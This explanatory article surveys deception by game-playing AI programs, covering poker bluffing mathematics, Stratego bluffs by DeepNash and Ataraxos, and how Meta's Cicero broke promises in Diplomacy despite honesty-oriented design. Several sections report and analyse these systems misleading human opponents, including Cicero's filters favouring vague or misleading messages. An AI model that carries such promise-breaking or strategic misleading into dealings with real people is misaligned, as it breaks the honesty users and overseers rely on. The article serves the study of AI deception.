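# Deception and unanticipated strategies in superhuman game-playing agents

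## What do these agents learn, and what counts as deception in a game?

Game-playing agents are computer programs that choose moves in games such as Go, poker, StarCraft II and Diplomacy. The strongest of the past decade learned much of their strategy by playing against copies of themselves, and several now beat the best human players. They make moves that would look deceitful if a person made them, and moves that no expert had thought of.

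Three cases give an idea of the range. In 2019 Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, made a large bet against professional players without holding the best cards, and they folded. Carnegie Mellon University's video *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) shows the hand with a caption describing it as a "massive bluff". Cicero, a program that Facebook's parent company Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, agreed with the player of England to set up a demilitarised zone, then quickly proposed to Germany that they attack England. Park, Goldstein and colleagues found this exchange in the game's transcripts (*AI Deception*, 2023). In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in a game where it played a move that professional commentators at first took for a mistake.

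### How the agents learn

Each of these programs has a policy, a rule for picking an action in every situation. The policy is usually a neural network, but in Pluribus it is a large set of stored probabilities that a search refines during play. Training adjusts the policy using a reward, a number that the programmers assign to outcomes, such as the chips won, or 1 for a victory and 0 for a loss. Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. The agent trains by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

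Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* (2019) describes one such loop. The algorithm, counterfactual regret minimisation, is related to reinforcement learning and starts from random play. It plays out a hand between copies of the program, then goes back over one player's decisions and works out how much better or worse each alternative would have done. This is possible because the copies' replies can be computed. Suppose the player's choice lost 100 chips on average and a big bet would have won 50. The algorithm then adds 150 to the bet's running total, called regret, and actions with higher regret become more likely in the next round. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* puts the cost of computing the basic strategy at about $144. The computation took eight days on one server and used no human hands as examples.

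In this training loop, the agent becomes more likely to bet big with a weak hand if copies of itself fold to that bet often enough. The same rule applies to any other bet, and nothing in the loop refers to honesty.

### Types of game

The strategies that self-play produces depend heavily on the game. Go is a game of perfect information because both players see the whole board, while poker is a game of imperfect information because players can't see each other's cards. In a perfect-information game, as Facebook AI points out, a good move is good no matter how often a player makes it. In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the player makes the same bet with other hands. For example, opponents will fold to a big bet from someone who never bluffs.

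Games also differ in how much the players' interests conflict. Go is zero-sum, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. If the rules of a two-player zero-sum game favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Self-play can approximate such a strategy without human examples. Talk is useless in these games, because anything a player gained by being believed would come at the listener's expense.

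Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game: players need allies to make progress, but each wants to win alone. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then submit their orders simultaneously, and their promises are not binding. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 paper on Cicero by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that an algorithm trained by self-play alone achieved superhuman results in two-player versions of the game but did poorly in games with several humans, because its policy did not fit the norms that potential allies expected. The researchers therefore trained Cicero's language model on records of human games, and in self-play they penalised the agent for straying too far from human behaviour.

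A bluff needs hidden information, and a broken promise needs a partner with some reason to believe it. Go has no hidden information and no allies, so AlphaGo's surprising move was neither a bluff nor a broken promise, even though people who could see the whole board failed to understand it.

### Which agents are superhuman

Facebook AI gives a usable test for "superhuman", which is that the program beats human opponents, including elite professionals, in the long run. Libratus, the two-player predecessor of Pluribus, passes this test, but AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II, does not clearly pass. Cicero's developers claimed human-level play at its debut. Two years later, *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reported a stronger finding from two dozen games between Cicero and people.

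| Agent | Game | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Superhuman | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016; Brown and Sandholm list Go among the games in which programs are superhuman |
| Libratus | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Superhuman | Beat four professionals over a combined 120,000 hands (Carnegie Mellon University) |
| Pluribus | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em | Superhuman | Won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time (Facebook AI) |
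| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Top human level | Better than 99.8% of active players (Park and colleagues) |
| Cicero, 2022 | Diplomacy | Strong human level | Top 10% of players with more than one game; mean score 25.8%, against 12.4% for its opponents (Bakhtin and colleagues) |
| Cicero, 2024 | Diplomacy | Superhuman in strategy, not in negotiation | Won 20 of 24 games (Wongkamjan and colleagues) |

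A big blind is a forced bet, 100 chips in the Pluribus matches, and 5 big blinds per 100 hands is a large margin by professional standards. But in a second experiment, with one human against five copies of the program, Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best in the world at this form of poker, lost only 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands. The standard error was 1.0, so his result is statistically indistinguishable from a draw.

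Cicero's 20 wins also make it look more dominant than it was, because each game had only two to four human players and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, 99 of 168 across all games. If every seat had an equal chance of winning, a copy of Cicero would have won about 14 of the 24 games. Stronger evidence is that, with each of the seven powers, Cicero finished on average with more supply centres (the territories that count towards victory) than humans who played the same power.

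### Two definitions of deception

Researchers who build deceptive game programs often don't define deception. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of the field gave no formal definition.

Park and colleagues define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes one-off errors. The outcome can be winning a game, pleasing a user or imitating training text accurately. The definition deliberately doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals, because whether AI systems have either is controversial. Park and colleagues care mainly about risk, and they think the risk depends on whether a system shows patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. They do find it plausible that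 some systems have beliefs and goals. Functionalism, the dominant view in the philosophy of mind, identifies a mental state by the role it plays rather than by what it is made of, and a state in a machine could play such a role. But some functionalists also require a particular kind of inner representation, and Park and colleagues did not want the case for regulation to depend on resolving that dispute.

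Similarly, biologists have long called a harmless fly's wasp-like stripes deceptive without claiming that the fly plans to deceive. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title, takes its formal definition from the study of animal signals and refers to false beliefs that secure "self-beneficial outcomes".

The drawback of Park and colleagues' definition of deception is that it is broad. It includes a language model repeating the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis because the myth is common in its training text, which many people would call a mistake rather than deception.

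An intent-based definition excludes it. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) proposed one, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats, and an attacker who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak signaller or sparing a strong one. The signaller scores 2 for escaping attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the attacker attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore scores 2 by defending, whereas it would score 1 by retreating honestly.

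On this definition the signaller deceives the attacker about a proposition, here "the signaller is strong", if three conditions hold:

- The signaller intentionally causes the attacker's decision. The test is what it would do if that decision were already fixed. If the attacker were certain to hold back, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3, so it defends for the sake of the effect.
- The attacker has a false belief. It acts as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and would act differently if it had seen weakness.
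- The signaller does not believe the proposition itself. It knows that it is weak.

This definition is also behavioural, because "intent" and "belief" here are facts about how an agent's choices would change if circumstances changed. It is stricter than Park and colleagues' definition, since the agent must act as it does because of what the other party will then do. The language model in the knuckle-myth example does not meet it, because its answer does not depend on what the reader does next.

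The second condition is the most open to dispute. After seeing a defence, the attacker can correctly infer a 90% chance that the signaller is strong. It holds a "false belief" only in the sense that, in the remaining one case in ten, it acts on the likelier possibility and loses. If deception must distort the victim's estimate of the odds, then no deception occurs at this equilibrium or in a well-balanced poker bluff.

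### The three cases under each definition

Park and colleagues list the Pluribus bluff among their examples of deception. (They describe Pluribus as a heads-up, or two-player, program, but heads-up poker was Libratus's game.) The bluff also fits the intent-based definition because it has the same structure as the war game. A player with a weak hand is in the position of the weak signaller, and the big bet wins only if opponents fold.

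Cicero's promise to England is deception under the first definition, but it is unclear whether it is under the second. Bakhtin and colleagues conditioned each message on the action that Cicero planned for the current turn, and the program recomputed its plan whenever it sent or received a message. Cicero could therefore agree to an action it planned to take, then change its plan a minute later. That would be a broken commitment (saying one will take an action and then not taking it) rather than a lie (a statement the speaker believes is false and makes to mislead the listener). Wongkamjan and colleagues also draw this distinction, but they still count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the listener with a false belief. However, Cicero also filtered out messages likely to worsen its own prospects, so the expected effect on other players partly influenced what it sent.

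AlphaGo's move is an unanticipated strategy, meaning effective play that neither the developers nor human experts had foreseen. It is not deception under either definition, because although commentators misjudged it, its strength did not depend on anyone misjudging it.

A move that the rules permit and all players expect arguably wrongs nobody. A poker bet is not a statement about one's cards, and no player has been promised the truth. Starace and colleagues come close to this view when they write that deceptive AI raises minimal concern in bounded settings where participants know about the deception beforehand. The argument is persuasive for Pluribus at poker. It is weaker for Cicero, whose Diplomacy opponents had accepted a game full of lies but did not know that one of the players was a program until Bakhtin and colleagues told them after the study ended. Even if nobody is wronged, an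 agent that misleads willing opponents has still learned to mislead, and whether that matters outside the game is a separate question.

### Ability, tendency in the game, tendency elsewhere

Much of the disagreement about these agents comes from confusing three claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that an agent can deceive. A few clear examples are enough to show this, if they are not accidents.

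The claim that an agent tends to deceive in its game is about frequency, so supporting it requires counting deceptions over many games, preferably with human players for comparison. Selected examples and counts can lead to very different conclusions, as they did for Cicero. Park and colleagues, working from selected exchanges, call it "an expert liar", but Wongkamjan and colleagues, who measured its messages across whole games, describe its "difficulty with deception and persuasion".

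The claim that an agent would deceive outside its game is the hardest to establish, and it means different things for different systems. Pluribus can only fold, call or raise, so it can mislead opponents only about its poker hand. For such a narrow system, researchers can ask whether similar training would produce a similar policy in another setting with hidden information, such as an auction. A general-purpose language model uses the same weights to play a game and to answer a customer, so researchers can train it on one task and test it on the other.

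## Why do poker and Stratego programs bluff?

If a poker player never bluffs, opponents fold when that player bets, so the player's strong hands win little. A game with a single bet is enough to show this and to calculate how often a player should bluff.

### A game with one bet

The pot contains 100 chips. One player, the bettor, is equally likely to hold an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, and knows which. The other player, the caller, holds a hand that beats only the worthless one. The bettor can bet 100 chips or check (bet nothing). If the bettor checks, the better hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet.

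If the bettor never bluffs, the caller folds to every bet, so the bettor wins 100 with the strong hand and nothing with the weak one, an average of 50. If the bettor bets with every hand, half of the bets are bluffs. A call then wins 200 (the pot plus the bet) half the time and loses 100 half the time, so the caller always calls. The bettor wins 200 with the strong hand and loses 100 with the weak one, again an average of 50.

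The best bluffing frequency is between never and always. P is the pot, B is the bet, and q is the share of bets that are bluffs.

1. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a strong hand. It breaks even when q(P + B) = (1 − q)B, which gives q = B/(P + 2B). Here that is 100/300, so one bet in three is a bluff.
2. The bettor always bets the strong hand. Since the two hands are equally common, one bluff for every two strong bets means bluffing with half of the weak hands.
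3. A bluff wins P if the caller folds and loses B if the caller calls. If the caller calls with probability c, bluffing breaks even when (1 − c)P = cB, which gives c = P/(P + B). Here the caller calls half the time.
4. The strong hand wins 100 when the caller folds and 200 when the caller calls, an average of 150. The weak hand earns 0 on average whether it bluffs or checks. Over both hands, the bettor earns 75.

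Both players must be indifferent, or one of them would change strategy. If calling made money, the caller would always call, and the bettor would stop bluffing. If calling lost money, the caller would always fold, and the bettor would bluff more. At these frequencies neither player gains by changing, so they form a Nash equilibrium. The figure of 75 is also the most the bettor can guarantee. Against the caller's best response, bluffing with a fraction b of the weak hands earns the bettor 50 + 50b when b is below one half and 100 − 50b when b is above it.

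The bluffs make no money on average. The extra 25 chips come from the strong hands, because an opponent who suspects a bluff sometimes calls.

The right number of bluffs depends on the size of the bet:

| Bet into a pot of 100 | Share of bets that are bluffs | How often the caller calls | Bettor's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25% | 67% | 67 |
| 100 | 33% | 50% | 75 |
| 200 | 40% | 33% | 83 |
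| 1,000 | 48% | 9% | 95 |

In this game, larger bets earn more and require more bluffs, but only because the caller never holds a very strong hand. In real poker the caller sometimes does, and a bet of ten times the pot can then lose a huge amount. Still, the table shows why a program that learns without human examples may make bets that look absurdly large to people.

### Does an equilibrium bluff create a false belief?

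Before the bet, the caller thinks there is a one-half chance that the bettor is strong. After it, a caller who knows the equilibrium puts the chance at two-thirds, which is exactly right. The attacker in Sahbane and colleagues' war game was in the same position, and in both cases it is hard to say what the false belief is.

The bettor doesn't gain from a miscalibrated caller either. If the caller underestimates how often the bettor bluffs and folds too often, the bettor earns more from bluffs but less from strong hands by the same amount, and still averages 75. If the caller calls too often, the bettor earns less from bluffs and more from strong hands, and the average is again 75.

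One objection is that each bluff still wins because the hand is hidden. A caller who could see the worthless hand would call and take 200 chips. Besides hiding the hand, the bet raises the caller's estimate of the probability that the hand is strong from one-half to two-thirds, even though the hand is worthless.

This reply is right about the single bet but less convincing about the bettor's policy. Half of the weak hands check, and a check reveals that the hand is weak. Averaged over all weak hands, the caller's estimate of the probability that the bettor is strong falls from one-half to one-third. The policy therefore leaves the caller better informed than before, though less well informed than honest play would. Park and colleagues' definition requires false beliefs to be induced systematically, so it arguably applies to the policy rather than the single bet. If so, a well-balanced bluff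 is a weaker example of deception than its place on their list suggests.

All of this assumes that the caller knows how often the bettor bluffs. A person playing against a new program has to guess, and may guess badly. Researchers can test whether a program's success depends on such bad guesses, and the developers of one poker program came close to doing so.

### How counterfactual regret minimisation finds the frequencies

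Real poker has too many situations to solve by hand as above. Most successful programs use counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the self-play algorithm behind Pluribus. It works separately at each decision point, which is defined by the player's own cards and everything both players can see.

1. Start with random play, so that each available action is equally likely.
2. At each decision point, calculate what each action would earn on average if the player had steered the game there. The calculation weights each result by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to that point. This is the counterfactual value.
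3. Subtract the value of the current mixture of actions from the value of each action, and add the difference to that action's running total of regret.
4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive totals. If no total is positive, play at random.
5. Repeat many times and average the strategies from all the rounds.

In the one-bet game, bluffing disappears and returns within a few rounds. In round one both players act at random, so half of the bets are bluffs and calling is profitable. In round two the caller calls every bet, so bluffing loses money. In round three the player with the weak hand never bluffs, so calling loses money. By round five the caller has stopped calling, and a bluff would win every time. But the running total for bluffing is still negative from earlier losses and takes two more rounds to recover. In round seven the player with the weak hand bluffs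 two-thirds of the time.

The strategies keep swinging like this, but their average settles down. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) summarises the theory. A player's total regret after T rounds is at most a constant times the square root of T, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. When this happens for both players in a two-player zero-sum game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

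The original form of CFR needs a table with an entry for every decision point. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid et al., 2017) puts the number of decision points in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em above 10^160. Earlier programs solved a simplified game of about 10^14 situations and translated the solution back to the full game, with poor results. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands.

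DeepStack does not store a complete strategy. Whenever it has to act, it runs CFR on only the next few actions, and a neural network estimates the value of what follows. To do this, it tracks the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played so far, and how much the opponent could expect to earn with each possible hand. It then calculates action probabilities for every hand it might hold, including those it doesn't have. This matters for bluffing because how often it should bluff depends on how often it would make the same bet with a strong hand.

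In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe a different approach for Libratus, in which one algorithm first computes a blueprint for the whole game and a second works out finer details during play. Like DeepStack, Libratus does not solve the remainder of a hand separately from the rest of its strategy.

### How the poker programs were tested

Luck makes poker results hard to interpret. Moravčík and colleagues mention that a better player can lose a short match because their rare bluffs came at bad moments. They therefore also used AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of a result came from the cards and the program's own random choices, and subtracts that amount.

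| Program | Opponents | Hands | Margin, in big blinds per 100 hands | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack (2016) | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 49.2 | More than 4 standard deviations above zero |
| Libratus (2017) | 4 specialists in two-player poker | 120,000 | 14.7 | 99.98% |
| Pluribus (2019) | 5 professionals at a time | 10,000 | 4.8 | p = 0.028 |

DeepStack won by a large margin. The professionals lost about two-thirds as much as they would have by folding every hand, which loses 75 big blinds per 100 hands. After the correction for luck, the margin was 48.6 big blinds per 100 hands, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. But this doesn't show that DeepStack was better than Libratus, because the two programs played different opponents. DeepStack's opponents described themselves as professionals when they signed up, and only 11 of the 33 finished the requested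 3,000 hands. Against those 11, the estimated margin was 39.4. DeepStack was ahead of all of them, and its lead was statistically significant against every player except one, who lost by an estimated 7.

Libratus faced harder opposition in four players whom The Gradient's *Libratus* describes as world-class. That article also gives the margin and significance shown in the table. Carnegie Mellon University reports that Libratus beat each of the four and finished more than $1.8 million in chips ahead.

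The evidence for Pluribus is statistically the weakest. Its margin, after correction for luck, is 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. There is also less theoretical support, because an equilibrium strategy does not protect a player from losing in a six-player game, so the case for Pluribus depends almost entirely on its results.

Moravčík and colleagues also tested whether DeepStack's play had a weakness an opponent could exploit. They used a program called local best response, which has full access to its opponent's probabilities and uses them to calculate how likely each hand is, given the bets so far. At each decision, it picks the reply that would earn the most if nobody bet again. It won more than 300 big blinds per 100 hands against four older programs, four times what it would win from a player who always folded, but lost more than 35 per 100 hands against DeepStack.

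Local best response was given DeepStack's exact bluffing frequency in each situation, and this did not help it win. The test cannot prove that DeepStack has no weaknesses, so a stronger opponent might do better. But the result is good evidence that DeepStack's bluffs don't depend on opponents having false beliefs about how often it bluffs.

### What people said about the bets

The professionals who played against Pluribus commented mostly on how it varied its play at random and on its bet sizes. Darren Elias thought its main strength was its ability to randomize consistently, which people try to do but rarely manage. Michael Gagliano noticed bet sizes that human players were not using at all.

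Brown and Sandholm compared Pluribus's play with poker folklore in their paper on the program. Its play supported the view that "limping" (entering a hand by only matching the big blind) is usually a mistake. But Pluribus made "donk bets" (opening a round with a bet after ending the previous round with a call) far more often than professionals do, though players traditionally regard them as a beginner's error.

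Neither observation measures bluffing. A donk bet can come from a strong hand or a weak one, and an opponent sees the cards only at a showdown. The impression that a program bluffs a lot may partly come from unusual bets that opponents could not interpret. Libratus did not copy its bets from people, because its techniques use neither human data nor expert knowledge of poker, as Tuomas Sandholm told Carnegie Mellon University.

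### Stratego and DeepNash

Stratego is a board game with far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the enemy Flag. The opponent sees where the pieces are but not what they are. Most pieces have a rank, from the Spy at 1 to the Marshal at 10. When two pieces meet, both are revealed and the lower rank usually loses, although a Spy that attacks the Marshal captures it. A poker player has to consider 1,326 possible hands, whereas a Stratego army can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways.

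In Stratego, a player bluffs by moving a hidden piece as if it were a different one. In one game, DeepMind's program DeepNash (Perolat et al., 2022) chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, as though it were the Marshal. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed Marshal and lost it to the Scout. In another game the hidden piece really was the Marshal, but the opponent apparently thought DeepNash was bluffing, attacked with an 8 and lost it. Similarly, a strong poker hand can win a bet because the opponent suspects a bluff and calls.

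In a third example, DeepNash moved a Scout towards the enemy Marshal, as a player would move a Spy. A few moves later it captured a piece of rank 5 that might otherwise have taken the Scout and revealed its identity.

Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer would naturally interpret the moves that way. They chose these games as illustrations, so the examples show that DeepNash could bluff successfully, but they don't show how often it tried or how often it failed.

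DeepNash learned these moves without CFR, whose table would be impossibly large for Stratego. Its method, Regularised Nash Dynamics, addresses the swings seen in the one-bet game by changing the reward to penalise a player for moving away from a reference policy. This makes learning settle at a fixed point instead of circling. The fixed point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games the sequence of fixed points provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, and DeepNash uses a neural network to approximate the same process for the full game of Stratego.

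DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place in its rankings. That made it an expert player, but later results suggest it was not superhuman. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that most strong players had left Gravon by then. DeepNash's opponents also didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where its opponents knew it was a program, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, but the championship record supports their criticism.

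### Ataraxos

The program Ataraxos is now the strongest known Stratego player. It played about 160 million games against itself and cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. One network learns to arrange the pieces and another learns to move them. A third network, trained afterwards, estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are.

Before each move, Ataraxos uses the third network to generate possible versions of the hidden board. It tries each candidate move on these boards, plays up to 40 moves ahead, and averages the estimated results. It then shifts its probabilities towards the moves that did well and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities.

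Two findings from the development of Ataraxos show how much depends on staying unpredictable. During training, Sokota and colleagues rewarded varied setups and penalised the policy for straying too far from random moves, then gradually relaxed both pressures. When they relaxed them too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play then lost variety, stopped improving and often became easy to exploit. When they removed the limit on how far the search could depart from the trained policy, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the 2095 it achieved without search. The unrestricted search was fitted too closely to how Ataraxos's own move network plays, and its choices worked badly against other opponents.

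In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, according to the paper and to press reports in October 2026, after the work appeared in *Nature*. Sokota and colleagues calculate a p-value below 0.00026 by assuming that the games were independent. They admit that this assumption is false, because Niemeijer was adapting as he played. Adapting probably helped him. The match lasted three weeks, he knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he received $100 for each win and $50 for each draw on top of a fee.

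Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. (Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports 39 wins and 2 losses, which doesn't match the paper.) In Barrage Stratego, a faster version with fewer pieces, it beat three of the world's top four players in 50-game series, but by smaller margins. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by only 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws.

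Spider's Web's *AI nauczyła się blefować. Najlepsi ludzie nie dali jej rady* describes Ataraxos's bluffing less accurately than its score. The article says the researchers' analysis found that Ataraxos uses some popular bluffs less often than people but takes risks in other situations that experienced players avoid. In the paper, this is a summary of what players noticed, and the "risks" are themselves bluffs, of kinds that people consider too dangerous to try. The paper doesn't count either side's bluffs, and nobody has shown that Ataraxos bluffs more or less than people do. Someone could count them, since the records of all 20 games against Niemeijer are public.

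The players also found that Ataraxos's setups had less predictable structure than human ones, and that its movements revealed less about which piece was which. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, told MIT News in remarks reprinted by Infobae that a person may be alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, while the program doesn't overcorrect or give the secret away. This kind of concealment is closely connected to bluffing. If a program moves a Scout and a Marshal in the same way, an observer will call the move a bluff when the piece turns out to be the Scout, and good concealment when it is the Marshal.

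Sokota and colleagues also applied their method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. In the two-player version, the agents averaged 24.65 points out of 25. Misleading a partner lowers one's own score, and a score this close to perfect is possible only if the players' signals are informative. The same learning method produced bluffs in Stratego and useful hints in Hanabi because the two games reward different things.

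## How did Cicero come to break its word when it was built to be honest?

Poker and Stratego programs can mislead opponents only through their moves, but Cicero also wrote to its opponents in English. Its developers tried to keep it honest by tying each message to its current plan, but Cicero had no procedure for warning the recipient when that plan changed. This explains most of the broken promises critics found in its games, although one exchange is harder to explain.

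### The rules of Diplomacy

The seven players (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete for 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 wins outright. Each turn, every army or fleet can hold its position, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across the sea. If two units try to enter the same region, the one with more support usually gets in. If support is equal, usually neither moves. Players therefore make little progress alone, and much of their negotiation is about who will support whom.

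Before each spring and autumn turn, players talk privately, always in pairs. Since orders are simultaneous, a player learns that an ally has broken a promise only when the orders are revealed, too late to respond that turn.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation, and sent 5,277 messages. Games ended after the game year 1908. Each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their supply centres, so ten centres scored four times as much as five. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with an equal share of 14.3%. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by the same team, Brown, Dinan and colleagues, lists the full rankings. Nine of the 82 human players had higher averages than Cicero, but six of them played only one game. Among the 19 participants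 who played at least five games, Cicero came second.

### From the board to a message

Meta (2022) outlined how Cicero produces a message when it announced the program. With the final orders added, a turn goes as follows:

1. A model that imitates human players estimates what everyone is likely to do, given the board and Cicero's conversations so far.
2. A planning algorithm called piKL adjusts these estimates towards moves that would benefit each player, while keeping them close to human play. Cicero then chooses the orders that do best against the predicted moves.
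3. The program forms an intent, which combines its own planned orders with orders for the player it is writing to. From the moves that this player might plausibly make, it picks the one that is best for Cicero.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes several candidate messages to fit the intent. It had learned from internet text and then from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games of Diplomacy.
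5. Filters reject some candidates, and Cicero sends one of the rest.
6. Cicero plans again as messages come and go. When time runs out, it submits its latest plan as its orders.

The planning step largely determines whether Cicero keeps a promise. Suppose a player has promised not to attack. The imitation model gives a high probability to keeping the promise, because people who write such messages usually mean them. It might say 90% for keeping the promise and 10% for attacking. The planner then predicts that the player will choose each action *a* with a probability proportional to

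τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the imitation model's probability, Q(a) is the player's expected score after the action, and λ controls how closely the prediction follows human behaviour. If attacking would raise the player's expected score by 5 percentage points, the predicted chance of an attack is 15% when λ is 0.1 and 94% when λ is 0.01. Cicero used values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, which allowed for opponents who keep their word as well as those who do not.

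For its own orders, Cicero chose the action with the highest value of Q(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ set to 0.003. In the example above, keeping the promise gets a bonus of 0.003 × log(0.9/0.1), or about 0.7 percentage points of expected score, so Cicero would attack if it expected to gain more than that. Even if the imitation model were 99% sure that a person would keep the promise, the bonus would be only 1.4 points. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this weight is small, and say that it made Cicero prefer actions consistent with its conversations when several actions had similar predicted values.

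The developers let the planner override the conversation because a program that always follows its conversations is easy to trick. In one test position, the imitation model gave a 94% probability to England moving an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, which England had not agreed to do, and the model gave Belgium an 85% probability. In the human games such thanks usually followed a real agreement, so the model treated the thanks as evidence of one. The planner corrected this weakness by rejecting moves that were bad for Cicero, but that meant it could also reject a move Cicero really had promised.

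Bakhtin and colleagues give an example of how quickly Cicero's plans can change. Cicero, playing France, asks England whether they should stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and moves its own fleet away. If England says it can't trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and sends the fleet to attack Edinburgh. So a peace offer can match Cicero's plan when it is sent, even if Cicero plans an attack after the next reply.

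### What the "truthful" games were for

To teach the language model to write messages that fit a plan, the developers needed to know the plan behind each human message in the training data. They could not simply use the orders the sender later gave. Suppose England promises to support France and then attacks it. If the developers had labelled the promise with the order to attack, the language model would have learned to promise support when planning an attack.

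The developers therefore trained a separate intent model to predict which orders a message appeared to promise. They trained it on turns in which players seemed to have done what they said. To select these turns, they calculated how likely a player was to begin the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and removed the 5% of turns where complaints were most likely. On 194 messages that the developers had labelled by hand, this filtering raised the share of correct labels from 93% to 97%.

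Park and colleagues write in *AI Deception* that Meta trained Cicero on a truthful subset of the data. This is true only of the intent model. The language model learned from nearly all the messages, including lies. Meta paired each lie with the orders the sender had falsely promised, so a lie about supporting France taught the language model how to promise support when Cicero planned to give it.

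This method is weaker when the plan is hostile, because people rarely tell a player that they are about to attack, so the language model had few examples of honest messages to a future victim. Bakhtin and colleagues admit that hostile plans sometimes gave the model inputs unlike those in its training data. In such cases, the model may have written the friendly messages that people usually write.

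### What the filters removed

The largest group of filters dealt with nonsense. Sixteen classifiers had learned to tell human messages from corrupted ones, such as those with the wrong place name, and they rejected 53% of candidate messages in the league. Simpler rules removed repeated messages, insults and about 100 words and phrases on subjects the program had no information about, such as "timezone" and "internet".

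Another filter looked for contradictions between a message and the plan. It estimated how likely Cicero's planned orders would seem with and without the message in the conversation, and rejected messages that made those orders noticeably less likely. A promise of peace should fail this test if Cicero is planning to attack. The filter removed 19% of candidate messages in the league. The developers tuned it on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted the plan. It caught 65% of those contradictions but also rejected 24% of the other messages.

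A third filter protected Cicero from giving away its plans. Brown and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who plans to play rock should not announce it. The program took eight candidate messages, predicted how the recipient would move after reading each one, and calculated how well Cicero's planned orders would do against those moves. If the results differed enough, it discarded the three worst messages. The developers set the threshold so that the filter would discard messages about 15% of the time.

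If Cicero is planning an attack, the strategic filter tends to reject messages that would lead the victim to defend, and the contradiction filter should reject an outright promise not to attack. The messages most likely to pass both are vague or about something else. Cicero may also suggest a move that hurts the victim, such as moving a defending unit away, because it proposes whichever of the recipient's plausible moves is best for Cicero. Such a message could mislead without misstating Cicero's own plan. This is an inference from the design, but *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, a LessWrong post, similarly concludes that Cicero can "definitely withhold information" and can "kind of lie".

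### How often messages matched the plan

Two expert Diplomacy players, both members of the development team, rated messages that the language model wrote in 126 situations. They judged 117 of the messages (92.86%) consistent with Cicero's plan. The figure was 83.33% for a model without intents and 76.19% for one that also lacked information about the board.

These figures are for messages before filtering, in situations the experts had selected because they were interesting. The messages Cicero sent were probably more consistent. In the tuning set for the contradiction filter, only 2% of messages contradicted the plan. If the filter had worked equally well in the league, where Cicero sent about 130 messages per game, roughly one message per game would still have contradicted the plan. The estimate is rough because the tuning messages came from an earlier version.

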